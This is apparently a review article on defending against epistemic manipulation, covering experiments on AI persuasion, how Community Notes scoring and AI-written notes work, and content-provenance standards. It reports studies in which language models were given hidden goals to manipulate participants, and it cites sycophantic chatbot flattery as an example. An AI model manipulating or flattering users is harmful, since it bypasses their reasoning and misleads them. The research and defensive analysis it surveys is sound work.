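# Defences against epistemic manipulation: tools for judging claims, AI representatives and coordination aids

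## What epistemic manipulation is and what the proposed defences are

Epistemic manipulation is changing what people believe by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, whether or not the resulting belief is true. "Epistemic" refers to how people form beliefs and judge what is true. *AI for epistemics*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists among the precedents the propaganda of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union and the campaigns of the tobacco and sugar lobbies. AI makes manipulation cheaper and extends its reach, because software can now argue with many people at once. Several groups propose using AI for defence as well, with tools that help people judge claims and sources, AI systems that act for one person, and aids that help groups deliberate, reach agreements and check that the parties keep them.

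### Where manipulation begins

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion, the concept closest to it, by the process used. A rational persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator gets around that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It follows that manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, and that whether it also damages the target's interests is a separate question. The European Union's AI Act is narrower, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

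Plain error also differs from manipulation. Someone who sincerely gives the wrong time for a train misleads the listener without exploiting any weakness in the listener's reasoning, and a correction normally settles the matter. Censorship, such as blocking a newspaper, limits the information people have without interfering with how they reason. But a government that also hides the block, so that the missing coverage looks like an absence of news, is manipulating readers too.

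People can be manipulated into believing something true. Suppose one operator runs five thousand accounts that all say a local bridge has failed its safety inspection, and it really has. Readers who believe this are right about the bridge, but they have still been manipulated, because they reasonably treat agreement among many separate people as evidence and the operator has faked that agreement. The harm extends beyond the bridge, since the operator can later use the same accounts to spread a false claim.

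Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, usually involves no intent to manipulate. For example, a chatbot might tell a café owner that a weak plan for a second branch is excellent. Akbulut and colleagues would exclude this case because they require a deliberate attempt to subvert someone's reasoning. The wider definition includes it, and arguably should, because the praise works through the owner's wish to be right, and errors of this sort all go in the same direction, unlike honest mistakes. But without the test of intention, blame is harder to assign, and an accuser has to show a pattern in the system's answers rather than a motive.

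Adverts tailored to a person's fears are the hardest to classify. An insurer that warns homeowners on a flood plain about floods is appealing to fear, but the fear fits the risk and the homeowners can check that risk. If the insurer sends the same warning to people on a hilltop because their browsing history suggests that they worry easily, it is relying on fear where it should rely on evidence. A rough test is whether the advert would still persuade someone who knew why they had received it. Many real adverts fall between these two cases, and the definition does not clearly classify them.

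### What AI persuasion can do

The software at issue is the language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and act through other software. Developers first train it to predict text, then adjust its behaviour with further training, called post-training. Users and companies steer the finished model with written instructions, called prompts. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task for someone, for instance by browsing websites and sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly responds to questions, an agent can seek out people to talk to.

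*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes such systems persuasive. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

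Personal tailoring, which people tend to fear most, added less than half a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points, while the gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training was 3.5 points. The best of eight prompts, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told it to be as persuasive as possible. The team also trained a scoring model to pick whichever of a dozen or more candidate replies was most likely to shift the listener's opinion. With its help, a small, freely available model was as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a would-be manipulator does not need a leading laboratory's budget.

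The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that 81 per cent were accurate, but the share for the newer GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent under the fact-heavy prompt. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of claims inaccurate. However, the false claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of fitting in more claims.

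Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, complicate that account. In two experiments with 19,145 people, they compared chatbots with real campaign adverts. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. The chatbots raised support by about 20 points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the fact-heavy prompt from the earlier study gave no overall advantage. It helped three models slightly and cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13, so the size of the threat seems better established than which prompts increase it.

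Campaign videos are a modest standard of comparison, and skilled people might persuade better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The AI systems beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the top performers of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After training against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points.

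Speed appears to explain much of this. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. AI also had an advantage in a separate experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with under 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

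But the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for about 14 minutes, which few voters would do unprompted. A single conversation therefore probably matters little, and the risk depends on how often people talk to persuasive systems.

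It is unclear whether any of this is manipulation. The models mostly used arguments, as honest persuaders do. Yet participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. If listeners take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case, making many claims bypasses their scrutiny and fits the definition of manipulation. If each point instead adds a little evidence, making many claims fits the definition only where the points are false or misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data do not show which explanation is right.

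Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind tested manipulation more directly. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was explicitly told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed opinions on policy more than one-sided information cards did, with no significant difference between the two. The explicit instruction did make the model more effective on some measures in finance and health. A defence that detects only emotional pressure would therefore miss much of what makes these systems effective.

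Persuasive AI can also harm people whom nobody has deceived. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, considers a world full of AI-written arguments that are very convincing but not reliably true. In that world, finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that its conclusion is true. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, in which the reason for a belief loses its force even if the belief is correct.

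### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

American campaigns have also taken up AI on a large scale, mostly to make adverts rather than to converse with voters. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 political adverts generated or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May (Wesleyan Media Project 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). Its researchers followed news reports and looked for disclaimers and AI imagery, and they regard the total as an undercount. By mid-October they had counted 220 (Greenwood 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*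 that final spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90 per cent of the adverts.

These sums measure how much AI-made advertising is used, not how much of it is deceptive or how many minds it changed. An advert with a computer-made background, for example, may be perfectly honest. In late October, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, 2026) described the electoral effect as yet to be seen and noted that no federal rules govern the practice. Some of the material plainly meets the definition of epistemic manipulation. PolitiFact examined fabricated clips of Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, reading out old social media posts that were real. As in the bridge example, the content was true but the evidence was forged, because the clips falsely showed him choosing to say those words on camera.

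### Two further routes to worse judgement

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review by 30 authors, including several of the persuasion researchers above, lists persuasion and manipulation as one of three mechanisms. This category includes both deliberate misuse and unintended harm such as sycophancy.

Their second mechanism is cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a machine. Most of the earlier evidence for harm came from surveys and interviews, which cannot establish causation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working unaided. Agents may take the habit further. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that a system that solves problems before its user has put them into words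 could reduce curiosity.

The remaining mechanism is a feedback loop in which people learn from AI output, new models learn from what people and older models have written, and the range of ideas in circulation narrows. Yang and colleagues argue that this already makes thinking more uniform and may eventually fragment it. Offloading and feedback loops can occur without manipulation, but they matter to defence because someone who has stopped checking claims, or who meets the same claim everywhere, is easier to manipulate. Yang and colleagues also expect the three mechanisms to amplify one another.

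### How the proposals developed

Writers on AI risk described the danger before the systems existed. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Persuasion Tools* appeared in 2020, and Beth Barnes followed with *Risks from AI persuasion*. Tom Davidson then proposed, as a remedy, training AI to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false, so that it could point them out.

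In 2024 the researcher Lukas Finnveden built this into a wider programme in *Project ideas*, which called for AI that flags dishonest tactics in conversation, outside checks on whether models deserve trust, and new organisations that would use AI to publish careful reviews of evidence. It also warned that people might ask their assistants to shield them from correct views that they find repugnant. A follow-up that August, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, proposed measuring progress by asymmetric persuasion, which is how good AI is at convincing people of true things compared with convincing them of anything at all. AI already has some of this capacity, since dialogues with it can talk people out of conspiracy beliefs.

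In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse listed super-persuasion and viral ideologies among the ways very capable AI could damage a society's judgement, although they expected its overall influence to be good. Forethought's 2026 series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes nineteen possible tools, from labels on misleading rhetoric to automated negotiation, and invites others to build them. Forethought also argued that good or bad public reasoning tends to reinforce itself, which would make early work matter more.

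### The three kinds of defence

Epistemic tools are software that helps people find out what is true or whom to trust. They include notes attached to misleading posts, records of where a claim or image came from, track records for public figures, honesty tests for AI systems, and assistants that warn users in the moment. They are meant to stop manipulation through bad evidence, such as forged clips, fake crowds, more claims than anyone has time to check, and chatbots that flatter users.

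An AI representative speaks, bargains or votes for a particular person or organisation, called its principal. It is meant to protect people who are outmatched. A company's system can put three dozen claims to a tired customer in a few minutes, and a representative can read and answer them just as quickly. In theory, false urgency and appeals to guilt should also work less well on a representative than on a person, though a representative can have weaknesses of its own, which its principal may not notice.

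Coordination aids help people find, make or keep agreements. Some rely on an AI mediator, which serves all the parties to a discussion rather than representing any one of them. Others let an inspector confirm that a party is keeping its word without seeing that party's secrets. These aids are meant to stop manipulation of what people believe about one another, for example through an invented consensus, an exaggerated picture of the other side's hostility, or a false assurance that a rival has honoured a deal.

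## Context notes on misleading posts, written by people and by AI

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter, that lets ordinary users attach notes with corrections or background to misleading posts. It began as a pilot in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Other users rate the notes, and a published formula determines from their ratings which ones appear. X's staff and professional fact-checkers don't make that choice. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025, which provides evidence from a live platform on whether people accept corrections from a machine.

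### From proposal to display

A note usually consists of one or two sentences and a link to a source. People who sign up as contributors start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once their rating record is good enough. At first only contributors can see a new note, which they rate "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes how X's software then recalculates the scores of some three million notes about once an hour, using ratings from about 1.5 million people. A note that scores high enough is held briefly, then appears beneath the post for everyone. Later ratings can take it down or bring it back until two weeks after its creation, when its status becomes final.

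*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88.1 per cent of the 1.85 million notes on X by January 2025 still needed more ratings. Another 7.9 per cent had helpful status, and 4.0 per cent had not-helpful status.

A plain majority vote would hand the choice of notes to whichever political side had more active raters. Community Notes uses bridging instead, which ranks content by approval from people who usually disagree. At its core is a statistical model that tries to predict every rating:

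predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is a baseline for the whole site, and the rater intercept measures how generously a particular person rates. The two factors are positions on a scale of viewpoint, which the software infers from who tends to agree with whom. On X these positions line up closely with politics, with left-leaning raters at the negative end. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and raises the predicted rating; when they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers it.

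The note intercept is the approval that remains after allowing for generous raters and for people favouring their own side, so X uses it to decide which notes to display. The software finds the intercepts and factors that best predict the real ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors (0.15 against 0.03), so the model mostly attributes approval to partisanship where partisanship could explain it.

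To appear, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. A note with an intercept below −0.05 is marked as not helpful. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), this can count against its author and the people who rated it helpful. Notes can also appear through variants of the model that X runs for particular topics and groups, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes. Since November 2025, a second scorer has displayed some notes that have fewer ratings.

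Suppose two notes each receive 40 ratings, 36 of them "helpful". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every rater is at either +0.5 or −0.5 on the viewpoint scale, and that the overall mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.3 for everyone. Those values are invented, but the penalties are those Laprevotte gives for X.

| | One-sided note | Two-sided note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +0.5 | 36 helpful, 0 not helpful | 18 helpful, 2 not helpful |
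| Raters at −0.5 | 0 helpful, 4 not helpful | 18 helpful, 2 not helpful |
| Share helpful | 90% | 90% |
| Note factor | 0.82 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Clears the core threshold | No | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the model predicts a rating of 0.93 from supporters (0.3 + 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.82) and 0.11 from opponents (0.3 + 0.22 − 0.5 × 0.82), close to their actual ratings. Viewpoint explains most of the approval, so the intercept is small. For the two-sided note, viewpoint explains none of the approval, so the intercept accounts for all of it above the baseline.

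The number of ratings also matters, because the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary raters who saw no merit in the note. With ten ratings in the same proportions, the two-sided note would score 0.32 and stay hidden, while with twenty it would score 0.41 and pass.

Other platforms have adopted the approach. TikTok calls its version Footnotes, and YouTube has tested a version. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, ended professional fact-checking in the United States when it introduced its own notes. As of September 2026, Meta's *Community Notes* page lists a full launch only in the United States and tests in 16 Latin American countries. Meta does not allow notes on advertisements, so the paid AI-made campaign adverts of 2026 could not carry them on its platforms.

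### Effects on the spread of misleading posts

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from the spring of 2023 that had a proposed note. Notes appeared on 6,753 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts with a synthetic control, an average of posts whose notes never appeared, weighted to match the real post's views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment its note appeared. They used the gap after that moment to estimate the note's effect. Over the next 48 hours, notes reduced further reposts by an estimated 45.7 per cent, likes by 43.5, replies by 22.9 and views by 14.0. Chains of reposting from person to person also became shorter.

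Over a post's whole life, the reductions were much smaller: 11.4 per cent for reposts, 13.0 for likes, 7.3 for replies and 5.7 for views. They were smaller because notes appeared late. The estimates imply that, by the time a note appeared, a post had already received about three quarters of the reposts it would have received without one.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a larger estimate from Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

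Neither team could choose at random which posts got notes. Slaughter and colleagues checked their method by pretending that each note had arrived an hour early, and found no effect in that hour, as they should if the method is sound. But their comparison posts were ones whose notes had failed to win agreement, and these may have been less clearly false, or more divisive, in ways that earlier engagement does not reveal. X's own early experiment did compare randomly chosen groups of users, and found that notes made people 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost misinformation. This kind of experiment misses knock-on effects, though, because a person who does not repost something also keeps it from their followers.

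All these studies count clicks, and a reader who decides not to share a post may still believe it. The effect on a single noted post is also weak evidence of the effect on the whole platform, because most misleading posts have no note. Laprevotte mentions an earlier study of the feature's gradual introduction that found only limited reductions in total engagement with misinformation.

### Notes written by AI

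If delay and short supply limit notes, faster writers should help. X now lets outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. These notes are labelled as AI-written and are judged by the same human raters as other notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes one such system, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and run from November 2025 to January 2026. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The study compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

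Their AI note writer used one language model to search the web and X for evidence, and a second to decide which posts needed a note. The second model dropped 29.0 per cent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9 per cent for lack of evidence, then wrote notes for the rest. Automatic checks covered each note's links, length and any opinionated phrasing.

Raters preferred the AI notes, but the size of the preference depended on their politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human ones among neutral raters. The gap was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, and it shrank towards both political extremes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two notes tied in 71.0 per cent of comparisons, the AI note won in 15.8 per cent and the human note won in 13.2 per cent.

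Yet X displayed only 13.07 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18.02 per cent of the human ones, probably because the AI notes tended to come later. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas a person could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds, 66.0 per cent of the human notes were written before the AI note arrived. Late notes attract fewer ratings (a median of 22 for the AI notes and 51 for the human ones), and notes with few ratings get lower scores.

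To avoid this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. More of the AI notes also cleared the display threshold, 2.40 per cent against 1.89, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Both percentages are so low because the restriction discarded most of the ratings. The trial gives good evidence that raters preferred the AI writer's notes, and weaker evidence that X would have displayed more of them had they arrived on time.

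Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources (58.2 per cent against 51.2 for notes written by people) and less often called them argumentative or biased (15.4 against 22.3). They also more often called the AI notes unnecessary (36.6 against 25.7), in many cases because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is a concern given the forged campaign clips of 2026.

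Miller and colleagues describe the rules that the same system sets for AI writers. A new AI writer must first submit 50 test notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, at least 98 per cent must pass an abuse filter, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that reach helpful status minus the number judged not helpful, all divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of the writer's last ten notes that received a verdict, the quota falls to two a day.

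Writers with a good record also get access to larger lists of posts. The smallest list gets about 430 posts a day. Several users have asked for a correction to each one, and half are more than ten hours old when they reach the list. The largest gets about 24,400 a day, and half reach it within about three hours of being posted. Writers with a strong record therefore now face less of the delay that held back Li and Bakker's notes.

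The Community Writer, an AI writer run by X's own team, produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those displayed, while its notes received 22 per cent of the ratings. It drafts several notes with two versions of the Grok language model, keeps the drafts predicted to be best received, and deletes notes whose early ratings are poor. Human writers still matter, since 30 per cent of posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal, though 42 per cent had no human proposal.

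Miller and colleagues also report that the number of notes going on display each day, from people and AI together, rose by 86.0 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. They attribute the increase to AI writers. But they only compare the figures before and after, and X introduced its second scorer during the same year, which may explain part of the rise. All six authors work for SpaceXAI, which runs both Community Notes and the Community Writer.

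Outside counts support the claim that AI-written notes have grown rapidly. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* attributes 7.4 per cent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026 to AI, and Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* puts the AI share of helpful notes at about 22.9 per cent in early February.

In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which people and AI write together. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions from the first three months, covering 10,600 posts. The notes improved with revision, especially when contributors challenged the main claim. Grok adopted 37.7 per cent of suggestions that criticised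 a source but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a value judgement.

Even so, only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone, because too few people took part. A collaborative note had a median of five raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for a human note, and only 40.9 per cent of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the collaborative notes, because 76.5 per cent of the posts they covered had no other kind of note and may have been harder cases or seen by fewer people.

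### Agreement, attention and control

The scoring formula measures agreement between people who usually disagree, and agreement is only indirect evidence of truth. Miller and colleagues report an encouraging check, in which researchers found 97 per cent of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined entirely accurate. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines. Where opinion is split, a correct note may never gain support from both sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that this problem is built into the method, which would make notes weakest where political manipulation is most likely.

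The opposite failure is a false note that passes because both sides share the mistake. X uses a single scale of viewpoint to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, and expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. A single scale suits a country whose main divide is between left and right. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that such a scale can fail where ethnicity, religion, language or caste also divide people. For instance, left and right might agree on a misleading note about a small religious minority, and the formula would count that as consensus.

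AI writers could make this worse, because their developers tune them to win approval. The Community Writer's models learn from notes that raters liked, and it chooses among drafts by predicting how raters will receive them. Hackenburg and colleagues used much the same technique to make chatbots more persuasive. It is harder to flatter both sides into approving a note than just one, and the Community Writer also compares some notes with screenshots of their sources. Still, training on approval will tend to reproduce any error that most raters share. Notes also don't help much when the deception doesn't depend on a false claim, as with the five thousand fake accounts reporting a real bridge failure, unless a contributor spots the coordination.

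A shortage of raters limits the system, however many notes AI can write. In June 2026, 54 per cent of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, too few in practice for a note to be displayed. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had passed every core check except the score. About a third would succeed if they received more ratings like the ones they had. But after the first day, 44.3 per cent of the older notes in that third received no more ratings that counted.

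Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already displayed, judged by eight measures of support and opposition from each side. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had displayed. Users to whom X had shown notes at random rated the added notes about as helpful as the ones that only X's rule had selected, though less helpful than X's displayed notes overall.

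Displaying notes faster also makes it easier for coordinated raters to push notes through. In Laprevotte's tests, five established accounts working together could push through 4.0 per cent of the notes they targeted under X's present rule, and 17.7 per cent once the new rule was added. The new rule made suppressing notes harder, however. A single account could block 24.4 per cent of its targets under the present rule, but only 5.6 per cent with the new rule added.

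Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, confirm that coordinated accounts can fake agreement between opposing sides. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, they estimate that fewer than ten extra ratings could lift up to 10.7 per cent over the threshold. That figure applies only to the core formula. X has other safeguards, such as searching for groups of accounts that rate together, and has since added protections against this weakness.

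People do try to sway the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* (2025) describes an account that posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. A note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the appeal worked. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. The Oversight Board advises Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until it can show that its safeguards work, and expects AI to make such networks easier to run.

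The concentration of control is harder to fix with a better formula. X's owner hosts the posts, sets the scoring rules, decides which posts AI writers may see, supplies the model that screens their test notes and runs the writer that produces half of the published notes. If Grok favoured a political party or the company itself, the bias could affect which posts received notes, and raters could not correct this because they only rate notes that have been written.

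There are checks on this. The Community Writer uses the same public interface and quotas as its competitors, people still decide which notes are displayed, and X publishes its code, notes and ratings. Most of the independent research described here depends on those releases. In its March 2026 opinion, the Oversight Board noted that Meta planned to publish similar data but had not yet done so. X's releases allow outsiders to detect a slant but give them no power to remove it, and X could stop publishing.

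### Community notes for everything

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes from social networks to the whole web. A browser would show a small AI-written card beside a questionable claim on any page, with a short correction and links to a fuller report. To avoid waiting for ratings, other AI models would predict whether a broad range of readers would find a card helpful. Readers' actual reactions would later be used to check and improve the predictions.

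Forethought estimates that AI-written context notes would cost roughly $0.01 to $0.10 per post. The estimate assumes that an AI system generates about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for) to decide whether a post needs a note, work out what the note should cover and write it. At ten cents, a note on a page with 10,000 readers would cost a thousandth of a cent per reader. Forethought calls the token count a very rough guess, with 100 probably too low and 10,000 probably too high, and expects images and video to cost more. A system as thorough as the Community Writer, which searches for sources, writes several drafts and runs some of its checks five times, would probably exceed the estimate.

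Prediction looks like a bigger obstacle than price. Most web pages have no pool of raters with known and opposing records, so the cards would often depend on the models' forecasts alone. The Community Writer already uses such forecasts to choose its posts and drafts. On X's four main lists, only 7.9 to 10.5 per cent of the posts for which it submitted notes ended up displaying one of them. Many of the other notes failed only because too few people rated them, so the forecasts are better than those figures suggest, but nobody yet knows by how much. Forethought, however, expects the main difficulties to be social. People would have to take up such a layer, perhaps because browsers and platforms build it in, and trust good versions of it rather than distorted ones.

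## Tracing claims to their sources and scoring who has been reliable

A context note corrects a single post. Readers may also want to know where the post's picture came from, what evidence lies behind its figures, and whether its author is usually right. Suppose a photograph of a flooded high street spreads online with a caption saying the town's new flood barrier failed last night. The photograph could be genuine and unedited and the caption still false, because the picture was taken in another town four years ago. The person who posted it could be a careful local reporter who made a mistake this time.

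A file's provenance is the record of which device or program made it and how people changed it afterwards. A claim's provenance is the chain of reports and evidence behind it. A track record summarises how well a speaker's past statements have held up. People sometimes confuse these, for example by treating a picture's valid file record as proof that it shows what its caption says.

### Signed records and watermarks

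The main standard for file provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and Amazon. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes how the standard works. It is by Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition.

A camera, editing program or AI image generator writes a statement of what made the file, when, and how it was edited afterwards. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the bytes it covers change. It signs both with a secret key and attaches the result, called a manifest, to the file. Later a validator, such as a checking website, recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. Validation should fail if anyone has altered the statement or the parts of the picture that the hash covers. A pass means the statement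 is the one the signer made, but whether it is true depends on the signer.

Manifests are easy to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a checker could deter people from stripping manifests only by treating a missing one as suspicious, which would require honest content to carry manifests too. Otherwise, genuine footage of a riot filmed on an old phone would also look suspicious. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested how 595 people in Britain and the United States reacted to such records. The records often made people doubt deceptive images, as intended, but incomplete or invalid records sometimes made them disbelieve honest ones.

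Manifests can also mislead while they are still attached. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed file without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location outside the protected part of the file, so the researchers could change it, and a validator displayed the false location. A photographer also got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect privacy. The researchers think that C2PA is promising but that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism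 or legal evidence.

An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. An encoder makes changes too small to notice, in a pattern that carries a short message, and a matching decoder reads the message. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark that carries 256 bits. An unmarked image would match about half of them by chance, and the detector reports a watermark when three quarters match. If each bit behaves like a coin toss, the detector would wrongly report a watermark in fewer than one in a trillion unmarked images.

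Watermarks usually survive compression and screenshots, but a determined attacker can remove them, for instance by having another AI model redraw the image. Attackers have also copied watermarks from one image to another. A politician caught on camera could use this technique to get genuine footage identified as AI-made.

Young and colleagues recommend linking manifests to watermarks, because a manifest holds more detail and a watermark lasts longer. The watermark carries an identifier, which a validator uses to retrieve the signed manifest from a database if the attached copy is lost. The researchers consider fingerprints, which are hashes designed to stay the same after small edits, too error-prone for public verdicts and useful mainly to investigators.

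Without such a link, the two signals can contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues put watermarked AI images through a signing process that described them as edited photographs and omitted their AI origin, as the standard permits. The signatures were valid, but the watermarks still identified the images as AI-made. Checking both signals together classified all 3,500 test images correctly. The researchers signed with their own certificate, which a validator with a strict list of trusted signers would question, but the Nikon case shows that a fake can be signed with a trusted key. They also made the watermarks themselves and did not try to remove them, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the check would perform against skilled forgers.

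### Labelling law in late 2026

The European Union and California now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that publish deepfakes to label them clearly. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), they must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor is responsible for it.

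Companies that make the generators have a separate duty to mark their output in a form that software can detect. The European Union gave systems already on the market four extra months, which ended on 2 December. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

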